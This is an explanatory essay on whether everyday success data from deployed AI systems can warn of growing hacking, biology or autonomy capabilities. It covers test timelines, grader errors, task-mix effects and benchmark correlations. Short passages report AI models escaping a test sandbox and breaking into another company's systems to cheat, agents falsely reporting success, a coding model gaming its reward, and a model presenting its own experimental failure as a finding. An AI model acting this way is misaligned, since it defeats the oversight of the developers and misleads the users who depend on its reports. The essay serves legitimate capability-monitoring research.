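# Does success on everyday tasks predict growth in an AI system's dangerous capabilities?

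## What would it mean for everyday success to warn of danger?

Companies that run AI systems can see how well those systems do everyday work, for example by tracking whether a programmer keeps a bug fix or a manager accepts a summary of ten reports. The same model may also be able to break into computer networks, help someone produce a dangerous virus, or carry out a long plan unsupervised. Developers test for those abilities before release and occasionally afterwards, but between tests they mostly see ordinary work. If success at that work rises, the dangerous abilities may have risen too, so developers could use the rise as a simple signal to test again.

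A *benign task* is ordinary, legitimate work that users give a deployed system, such as fixing code or summarising papers. A *hazardous capability* is an ability, chiefly in cyberattack, biology or autonomous action, that could cause severe harm if a person or the system itself used it. *Deployment telemetry* is the data a developer records from real use, such as success rates, session lengths and how often people step in.

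Skills do not divide neatly into benign and hazardous ones. Code that finds a flaw in a program, for example, helps both the person fixing it and the person exploiting it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill as dangerous when it weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. In its account, a would-be attacker already has some money, expertise, materials or access, and a model may supply some of what is missing. The same model can therefore help a well-equipped laboratory a great deal and a novice very little, or the reverse.

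*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. The difference has a mathematical form. In the standard model from test theory, a system with ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $a$ sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that tendencies do not behave this way. An agent that is offered several gambles does badly if it is reckless and badly if it is too timid to take a good bet, so they replace the rising curve with a hill.

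Capability and propensity both matter for judging danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats capability tests as evidence of what a system could do, and calls for separate tests of propensity to judge how likely harm is. CSIS describes a case from July 2026 that involved both. OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain information that helped them cheat. The models needed capability to break in, but that they tried to get the answers at all was a matter of propensity. A rising success rate on benign tasks is at best evidence of capability.

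### Slow tests, fast systems

A *dangerous-capability test* measures a hazardous capability directly, usually with the model's safeguards off. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. Testers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they already consider safe, which takes days. They can test for "bottleneck" skills, such as the laboratory know-how without which novices can't grow a pathogen. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. Or they can simulate much of the harmful project, with some novices using the model and others using only conventional resources. The Forum calls such simulations "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that testers can run one for every model.

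Much of the work goes into *elicitation*, the effort, tools, prompting and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cautions that testers can badly underestimate a model without it. The techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), include better prompts, internet access, picking the best of several answers, and a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Under guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, testers also separate "spurious"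 failures, which an easy fix removes, from real limits of the model.

Researchers often report results for hacking and autonomy as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR times human experts on most of its tasks, then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's successes and failures, using the experts' time as a proxy for difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third.

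METR needs at least one to two weeks for one such measurement, and skips some releases because it lacks capacity. METR (2024) meant its testing protocol for risks from autonomous systems to be "relatively cheap", and assumed a small team and a budget of a few million dollars.

A deployed model can change many times during a two-week test. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trains on its users' reactions with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good outputs. Cursor collects a batch of real use, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and ships a new version, or checkpoint, as often as every five hours. At that pace, a two-week test would end about 67 checkpoints after the one it began with. Cursor runs each checkpoint through its evaluation suites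 before shipping it, but it does this to check for regressions, meaning signs that the model has got worse, and a new hacking ability would not count as one.

Dangerous capabilities can also jump without a new product name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack, including one that no model had completed before. A system can change even while its model stays the same, as engineers improve the scaffold or the system accumulates notes from past sessions that it reads in later ones. Users also find better techniques, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time.

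How long a test result stays useful depends on how fast the system drifts. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, work this out for the reliability of an agent that conducts job interviews. If $P_0$ is the uncertainty (as a variance) just after an evaluation and unexplained changes in the agent add $q$ every week, the uncertainty after $s$ weeks is $P_0 + qs$. The result stops being useful once that sum reaches $D^2$, where $D$ is the smallest change that matters to the firm. For their agent, with $D$ set to the largest effect of any logged update, this took about five weeks, a rough figure that rests on a few sudden shifts. The same reasoning applies to hacking, although the five-week figure should not be carried over. If a system changes every day, a quarterly test of it is out of date for some unknown part of the quarter.

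CSIS recommends reassessment after material changes in a model's performance. Somebody has to notice the change, and telemetry is already there.

### A coding assistant over three months

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant. Users keep 65% of the changes it makes to their code in early January and 75% by the end of March. The company last tested the assistant's hacking ability at the start of January and is due to test it again in April. (This example is invented, though Cursor's Composer works in much this way.) What could have caused the increase?

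- Further training on user responses made the model a better programmer. Or the supplier of the underlying model updated it without changing its name, a possibility Zhang and Esposito raise for their own agent.
- The model is the same, but a new scaffold lets it run the code and correct its mistakes before the user sees them.
- Stored memory has filled up with facts about the customers' own projects. This helps with those projects and perhaps with nothing else.
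- The users changed. They learned what to ask for, or the dissatisfied ones left.
- The work got easier. If the assistant succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, an even mix gives 65%. A mix of 70% easy and 30% hard gives 75%, with no change in the assistant at all.
- The assistant attempts less. Cursor reported that a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01.
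- Training taught the model to exploit the measure. Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost nothing for code it had not written.
- The model's propensities shifted. It now goes ahead where it used to refuse or hedge, with no more skill than before.
- The scoring changed. This would not affect a simple count of kept edits, but many firms use human reviewers. Two of Zhang and Esposito's reviewers, scoring the same batches, differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the 0.53 by which the agent improved over the whole study.

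Several of these can be true at once. Only some give any reason to worry about hacking, and we can't tell from the success rate alone which ones are true.

### Three links that can each fail

When users keep more of the code, the company has to rely on three separate claims to infer from this that the assistant may have become a better hacker.

1. **Recorded success reflects real benign ability.** If the assistant was merely getting easier tasks, the argument stops here.
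2. **Benign ability reflects a general ability**, something that would also show in work the users never asked for. An assistant that has learned one popular web framework by heart is better at its job and may be no better at anything else.
3. **General ability drives the hazardous one.** Hacking may instead depend on specialised knowledge that general improvement does not bring. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the awkward opposite case as well, models that look alike on general tests while one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

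Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which starts from automated driving, sets out three questions for any operational measurement: which claim it supports, under what conditions, and on what assumptions. If a user keeps an edit, that is fairly direct evidence that the user was content with it, but as evidence about hacking it is only a proxy for another proxy.

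The correlation between the two ends of the chain can be much weaker than the correlation at each step. Suppose each quantity correlates with the next at 0.8, which is high by the standards of social science. If each one affects only the next and all the relationships are linear, the correlation from end to end is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the success rate accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in hazardous capability. Without those assumptions, the end-to-end correlation could be as low as −0.35. A correlation that low seems unlikely for AI abilities, but finding out requires measuring the success rate and hazardous capability against each other.

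### What "predicts" has to mean

Economists distinguish *leading indicators*, such as building permits, which tend to turn before the wider economy does, from *coincident indicators*, such as employment, which turn at about the same time. For the coding assistant, let $T_S$ be the date on which the success rate crosses an alarm level the company fixed in advance, and $T_H$ the date on which hacking ability crosses the level that would call for stronger safeguards. The *lead time* is $T_H - T_S$. A *missed warning* occurs when hacking ability crosses its level with no alarm beforehand. A *false alarm* occurs when the alarm is raised but hacking ability does not cross its level within the period the company had in mind. Lowering the alarm level reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer a lower level, since running an unnecessary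 test is less serious than missing a dangerous ability.

If one general ability drives success on both everyday and hazardous tasks, everyday success can still rise first, because hazardous tasks may be harder. In the test-theory formula with $a = 1$, as ability rises from 0 to 1, success on a benign task of difficulty 0 goes from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect, while success on a hazardous task of difficulty 3 goes from 5% to 12%. This early warning fades as ability grows. When ability reaches 3, success on the hazardous task is at 50% and rising fastest, but success on the benign task is already at 95% and has little room to rise. If the hazardous task is no harder than the everyday ones, everyday success gives no early warning.

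A coincident indicator can still be useful, because the company sees the success rate every day but sees hacking ability only when it tests. Suppose hacking ability crosses its level in week 6 and the next test is in week 13. A success rate that jumps in week 6 has a lead time of zero but still lets the company start testing seven weeks early. To have results *before* the crossing from a test that takes two weeks, the company would need the jump by week 4, or earlier if new safeguards take time to build. The phrase "leading indicator" tends to blur the difference between warning before a scheduled test and warning before the ability appears. The Frontier Model Forum uses it for quick benchmark checks during training that pick out which models need full assessment. These checks come before the full assessment but may not come before the ability.

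Everyday success also has to predict dangerous capabilities better than a guess from the date and the last test result. AI abilities of nearly every kind have been rising, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate. For example, in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Someone who knew that figure but had seen no telemetry would expect the length to grow by more than half over three months. Two models that came out soon afterwards improved faster than the estimate. The estimate describes successive models from several companies, so it is a poor forecast for one assistant.

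Finally, testers observe only test results, not the hazard itself. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this with a "test sensitivity" function, the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach a given level of danger. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst possible. So if the assistant's success rate jumps but the company's hacking tests find nothing, the jump may have been a false alarm, or the company may have failed to draw out the model's hacking ability.

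## How well does success in ordinary use measure what a system can do?

A developer rarely learns for certain whether its system did a job properly. For example, a lawyer might ask for a summary of a contract, read it and close the window. The log records the request and the summary, but not whether the summary left out an important clause. Developers therefore score success indirectly. They have another model read the transcript, or count how often users correct the system. For code, they can check whether a programmer merged it into the project's main version. For agents, they can count how often a person steps in during a session.

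All four methods make mistakes. If a company is watching for a rise, a constant error does limited harm because it affects January and March alike. Errors that grow or shrink as the system, its users and their work change are a bigger problem.

### Scoring real work

A model grader can read millions of transcripts, including the many in which the user gives no reaction. But it usually has access only to the transcript, and agents tend to report success even when they have failed. Zapier, which connects office software, runs a benchmark that checks the state of the apps after the agent has finished. In one analysis on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent had reported finishing the task in 72% of failures for Anthropic's Opus, 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% for Google's Gemini. A grader that relied on these reports would count all of those failures as successes.

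Model graders can also become less accurate as the work improves. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helps run the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects such as floor plans and animated advertisements. Human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that the Center tuned on four older models until it accepted about as many projects as the humans did, roughly 3%. When the Center tested two newer models, humans accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.33% of Opus 4.8's, while the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. The humans' acceptance rate had risen to between two and two and a half times its old level, while the judge's had risen about sixfold.

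The judge still ranked the models almost correctly (the rank correlation with the human results was 0.90), so a company could have used its rankings to learn that something had improved, but not by how much. In the floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model it should have rendered was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of computer use that agents are still weakest at.

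A short formula shows how a grader can produce a false rise. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $\alpha$ the chance that the grader passes a real success, and $\beta$ the chance that it passes a failure. The recorded rate is

$$R = \alpha p + \beta(1 - p)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a grader records 95% of true successes as successes ($\alpha = 0.95$) and also records 30% of failures as successes ($\beta = 0.30$). If the true success rate is 50%, the recorded rate is 62.5%. If a new version does no better but describes its failures more convincingly, so that $\beta$ rises to 0.50, the recorded rate rises to 72.5% with no real improvement. If the grader's error rates had stayed constant, each percentage point of real improvement would have raised the recorded rate by only $\alpha - \beta$, or 0.65 of a point.

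Users' corrections have a great advantage over a model's verdict because they come from the person who knows what was wanted. But they don't capture mistakes that the user doesn't notice, or cases where the user notices a mistake, gives up and does the job by hand. Users also sometimes make "corrections" only because they have changed their minds. Merging code is a stronger sign of approval because the programmer has to live with the result. Even so, a programmer may rewrite half the code before merging it, or merge it without reading it, and maintainers may reject good code for a feature they no longer want. Some faults are found only months after the merge.

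Interventions are hard to interpret because users sometimes step in when the agent hasn't failed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude, partly through Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But about a fifth did not reflect a failure by the agent, because the user had received enough help to carry on alone, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements.

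How often users interrupt an agent also depends on their experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), and more experienced users do so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. So a company's interruption rate might rise because its users have come to trust the agent, or fall because many beginners have just signed up.

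People may intervene more or less often as tasks get harder. In Claude Code, people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. On Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, people are involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. The agent also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks more questions may well need fewer interruptions without being any better at the work.

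### Two million transcripts

The Anthropic Economic Index is a running study of how people use Claude. For the January edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million chats on Claude.ai and a million API transcripts from 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. The researchers compared its judgments with a human's on a small set of chats whose users had sent in feedback, and on internal and synthetic data for the API. Claude's judgments matched the human's more closely when it was asked a simple question than an elaborate one. The researchers are confident that the measure is directionally accurate, but warn against treating it as exact.

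With a million conversations, chance error is only about a twentieth of a percentage point, so any doubts about the figures concern what they measure.

Claude succeeded in 67% of chats and 49% of API transcripts. Within the chats, the rate was 61% for developing and debugging software and 78% for "personal life management". Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that called for less than a high school education and 66% of college-level tasks, a surprisingly small difference.

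Success also fell with task length, measured as Claude's estimate of how long a person would need to do the task alone. On the API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chats, success fell more slowly, and the fitted line reached 50% only when Appel and colleagues extended it to about 19 hours. On METR's test, which gives every model the same tasks, the 50% point is two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic names as the main model in the November sample.

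The estimates of two hours, 3.5 hours and 19 hours are thus all for the same model, and they differ largely because of the setting. A person in a chat can break a long job into pieces and correct mistakes along the way. The API data consist of single requests and replies, separated from any longer exchange they belonged to. In both settings, users also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they avoid tasks on which they expect it to fail, its recorded success overstates how well it would do on everything they might have asked.

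Users' choice of tasks matters most for a company hoping for a warning. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might show no improvement in their data, because people may respond by giving it harder versions of the same kinds of task. Recorded success could then stay flat while the model improves in the way the company wants to know about.

Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise for 5 to 12 February, again with a million records from each source, and also looked at how long people had been using Claude. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about five percentage points more often than the rest. Easier work may explain some of this gap, since comparing the two groups within the same narrow task, such as valuing a specific company, reduced it to about three points. Adding controls for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the country raised it to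 about four.

Anthropic thinks people may be learning by doing. It also acknowledges that early adopters may be unusual, and that people who signed up a year ago and got poor results have probably left. Controlling for task and country can't correct for those departures. Under either explanation, a company tracking its success rate would have to allow for the effect. If learning adds three or four points, a stable group of customers could raise the rate by that much with no change in the model. A change in the mix of users alone would add less. If long-standing users have a success rate five points higher than newer ones, raising their share of traffic from 40% to 60% adds one point.

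The work also changed between the two samples. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats, partly because of winter holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Coding kept moving from the chat product to the API, where Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls. Anthropic labels each call as a separate task, so one programming job may count once in the chat data and many times in the API data.

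### Harder work can hide a gain

In the invented example of the coding assistant, easier tasks could raise the success rate even if the assistant didn't change. Harder tasks can also hide improvement, which is worse for a warning system. If an assistant gets better at both easy and hard tasks, and its users notice and bring it more of the hard ones, its overall success rate could stay flat or fall.

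| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 20% | 72% |
| After | 85% | 50% | 50% | 67.5% |

The assistant is better at everything, but its overall success rate has dropped by 4.5 points. If a company had set an alarm for rising success, it would not go off.

The drop separates into two parts. If task type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the work and succeeds at rate $s_k$, overall success is $S = \sum_k w_k s_k$. Writing $s'_k$ for the new success rates, the change is

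$$\Delta S = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta s_k + \sum_k s'_k\,\Delta w_k$$

The first sum holds the mix of work constant and changes only the success rates, which gives a gain of 6 points (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10). The second measures the effect of the change in the mix, which is a loss of 10.5 points (85 × (−0.3) + 50 × 0.3). The company wants the first sum, so it applies the old shares to both periods, and overall success rises from 72% to 78%. With the new shares, it would rise from 60% to 67.5%. The size of the gain depends on the shares, but any shares applied to both periods would show a gain, because the assistant improved on both kinds of task.

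The mix of tasks in real traffic can shift the average this way too. By the Economic Index's figures for chats, overall success would rise by 1.7 percentage points for every ten percentage points of traffic that moved from software to personal life management. Appel and colleagues also found that success was lower in countries whose users wrote more educated prompts, but higher in US states whose users did so. The pattern among states disappeared once they controlled for other factors. They suggest that educated populations may attempt harder tasks.

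Reweighting works only if the tasks under each label stay equally difficult over time. "Fix a bug" can mean correcting a typing error or tracing a fault through forty files, and users with a better assistant will ask for the second more often. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a human helps with code, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on freelance projects that took humans longer. Current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish some programming tasks in minutes that would take a person hours.

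A fixed set of tasks avoids this difficulty because users can't change what they ask for. With customers' permission, the company saves a few hundred real tasks, along with the files as they were at the time, and has each new version of the assistant attempt all of them with the same tools and time limit. Human graders who don't know which version produced which result score at least some of the results. With about 450 tasks, a rise from 72% to 78% is roughly two standard errors, which is enough to take seriously, and the comparison is usually more precise than that because both versions attempt identical tasks.

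Testing on saved tasks has some drawbacks. A saved task can't reproduce the back-and-forth of a chat. If the assistant trains on its users' work, as Cursor's Composer does, the company has to keep the saved tasks out of training, or the assistant may learn the answers. The tasks also age, and the assistant eventually solves nearly all of them.

Developers can also keep the old version running and send it a random share of the same week's traffic. On average, both versions then get the same mix of users and tasks, so a difference in their results cannot be due to users getting better at using the system or to changes in the work. These tasks are fresher than those in the fixed set, but they still have to be scored, and a persuasive new version could still fool the grader.

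### What people let an agent do

Telemetry also records how much autonomy people give a system. The autonomy a model exercises in practice depends largely on what users allow, and Anthropic calls the gap between this and the autonomy the model can handle *deployment overhang*.

The main evidence comes from the longest turns in Claude Code. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure barely changed during the study. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic observed that it rose smoothly across model releases. If the models' abilities had been the only cause, it should have jumped at each release. Anthropic concludes that existing models were capable of more autonomy than people had been giving them.

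Anthropic's staff provided a second piece of evidence. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude graded both difficulty and success, so the caution about model graders applies here too. The employees also gained experience over those months, but if experience raises success by only the few points that the Economic Index found, it can't account for a doubling unless the starting rate was very low. I expect that better models and a better product caused much of the improvement.

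The smooth rise is good evidence that something besides the models contributed, perhaps growing trust, more ambitious projects or the product's daily improvements. It is much weaker evidence of how large the overhang is, because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner, which shortens its turns. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, as the number of users doubled and people came back from the holidays to more narrowly defined work, but this doesn't mean Claude had become less capable. Comparing Claude Code's 45 minutes with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, doesn't measure the overhang either, because METR's figure is how long the tasks would take a person and the 45 minutes is how long Claude worked.

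When a model can do more than users ask of it, usage data reveal its abilities late. Suppose a model released in November can already manage half-day jobs, but users discover this over the winter and session lengths don't rise until January. The delay matters little to a company that tested the model thoroughly at release, but a company that relies on telemetry to notice an unannounced upgrade could learn of it months late. It could also raise an alarm in January about a model that hadn't changed since November, although by then people would be giving the model more room to do damage. Running a fixed set of tasks without human intervention avoids this delay because the results don't depend on how much users trust the model.

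### Eleven tasks at Epoch

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October test gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch scored each result against a checklist of what it would expect from an employee, where 100% meant that it could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision every time. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was testing so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A grader would have to understand the experiment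 to see what had gone wrong.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two were about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met Epoch's contractor standard on analysing a data centre.

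If we count only work fit for an employee, both leading models scored zero, and the 17-point difference disappears. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a system meets each one independently with the same probability. It gets all ten right 1.3% of the time at 65% per requirement, 14% of the time at 82%, and 60% of the time at 95%. Real requirements are not independent, but a pass-or-fail measure such as merged code can behave similarly, barely moving during a long improvement and then rising steeply. Partial credit shows the improvement earlier but requires much more grading.

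Epoch's set of tasks also needs updating. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping a task that a system has mastered lowers the system's average score, so a company that does this has to rescore the old version of its system on the reduced set before comparing it with the new version.

The 17-point gap is a rough figure, since it comes from a small number of tasks at one organisation, and other work ranks the models differently. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, runs a benchmark called GDPx with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but finds it poor at software engineering. The models' predecessors had a similar split even within Epoch's index.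 Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company whose customers mostly write code would have seen Fable 5.1's lead in its telemetry, and might have wrongly concluded that Fable 5.1 was also ahead overall.

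## How strongly do AI abilities rise and fall together?

Suppose the company with the coding assistant has dealt with these problems and knows that the assistant has become a better programmer. Whether the company should worry about hacking depends on how closely different abilities rise and fall together. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different models. A model that does better than others at one kind of work usually does better at other kinds too, and this also holds for tests of hazardous knowledge. It is harder to work out how much a company can infer from this pattern.

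### One score from a table of benchmarks

Here are invented scores for four models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Chemistry | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 36% | 46% | −2.41 |
| B | 45% | 48% | 62% | −0.10 |
| C | 55% | 64% | 58% | 0.70 |
| D | 85% | 52% | 74% | 1.82 |

Model D leads in coding and chemistry but comes second in maths. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) summarises such a table with one number per model, losing as little information as possible. It first puts the columns on the same scale by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. D's 85% in coding becomes +1.4, because the average is 50% and the standard deviation is 25 points. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights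 would always increase the differences.) Here the weights are 0.63 for coding, 0.49 for maths and 0.60 for chemistry, and each model's weighted sum is the general score in the last column.

This weighted sum is the *general capability component*, the single combination of benchmark scores along which models differ most. In the example it explains 80% of the variance, so if we guessed every standardised score from the general scores alone, the squared errors would add up to 20% of what they would be if we guessed the average each time. The *residual* is the part of a score that the component doesn't explain. We would predict about 53% in maths from C's general score, but C gets 64%, so its residual is 11 points. Repeating the search on the residuals gives a second component, then a third, and each explains less of the variance than the one before.

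A large first component is not guaranteed. If the three benchmarks had nothing to do with each other, each component would explain a third of the variance. If instead $p$ benchmarks all correlate with each other at $r$, the best weights are equal ones, and the first component explains

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (p-1)r}{p}$$

The numerator is the variance of the equally weighted sum, and the denominator is the total variance, to which each standardised benchmark contributes one. If the correlations differ between pairs of benchmarks and $r$ is their average, the formula gives a minimum, because the PCA weights capture at least as much variance as equal weights do.

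*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides data to check the formula. It collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and found an average correlation of 0.675. The formula predicts that the first component should explain (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70.2%, of the variation in scores. It actually explained 70.8%.

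The finding that one component explains 70% of the variance adds little to the correlations themselves, because with many benchmarks that share is close to the average correlation. A model's relative performance can still differ considerably between benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.675, a model one standard deviation above average on one benchmark will on average be 0.675 standard deviations above average on another, give or take about 0.74.

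### Scaling laws without training anything

Others noticed this pattern before Ren and colleagues. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) cites an earlier analysis by David Ilić in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on two sets of benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues added a way to make predictions from the pattern.

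An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. To find one, a laboratory trains the same design at several sizes and fits a curve. This is expensive and usually yields only three to five points, and the curve holds only for that design. Ruan and colleagues wanted to use the many models that others had already trained. This was difficult because families of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, differ greatly in how much ability they get from the same computing power.

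They began with a table of 77 models from 21 families, scored on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. PCA gave a first component that explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was an average of everything. The second leaned towards mathematics and code, and the third towards programming. Write $S_m$ for the three component scores of model $m$. Within each family $f$, the scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $C_m$:

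$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability. The last step was to predict accuracy $Y_m$ on some harder task from the component scores, using one S-shaped curve for all families:

$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Because $S_m$ comes straight from benchmark scores, the second equation works even for a model whose maker keeps its training compute secret.

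Ruan and colleagues then tried to predict strong models' performance from that of weak ones, including on abilities such as three-digit subtraction. Some researchers had called these abilities "emergent" because they seemed to appear suddenly once models got big enough. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curve to weak models, in most cases 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and it accurately predicted how the stronger ones performed. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. The abilities rose along a smooth but steep curve, which looks like a jump when only five models are plotted.

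They did the same for agents, which have to take many actions in a row. Simple question-and-answer benchmarks predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, and the programming benchmark was weighted heavily in those predictions. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions for emergent abilities remained accurate.

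The agent result is the most relevant to our question, since hacking and autonomous action are also agent work, but it has the least evidence behind it. The team held out the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other. The agents used simple scaffolds, and the study did not cover further training of a finished model or heavy use of computing power when answering. Both have since become major sources of improvement.

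### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Ren and colleagues suspected that developers were presenting general progress as progress on safety, so they correlated each of a long list of safety benchmarks with the general score. Some of these benchmarks measure dangerous knowledge. For example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that someone building a weapon or planning an attack would need to answer.

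| What the test rewards | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|
| Lacking hazardous biology knowledge | −0.875 |
| Lacking hazardous chemistry knowledge | −0.811 |
| Lacking hazardous hacking knowledge | −0.860 |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 |

The minus signs need explaining. Ren and colleagues rescored every test so that a higher number means a safer model, which for WMDP means a model that gets more questions *wrong*. Turn the scoring back round and the correlations are +0.875, +0.811 and +0.860. Models with higher general scores know more about hazardous subjects. (These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps.)

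The tests of hazardous knowledge follow the general component about as closely as the ordinary benchmarks that define it. Their correlation with it is 0.86, while a typical benchmark's is about 0.84, the square root of the 70.8% of variance that the component explains. The average of 0.675 is the wrong comparison for 0.86 because it relates single benchmarks to each other, and a single benchmark correlates better with a composite than with another single benchmark.

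If the general component is the only thing connecting a benign benchmark with the hacking questions, the two should correlate at about 0.84 × 0.86, or 0.72. This figure covers the last two links in the chain from everyday success to danger. The coding-assistant example assumed 0.8 for each link, or 0.64 together, which was a little low, at least for tests like these.

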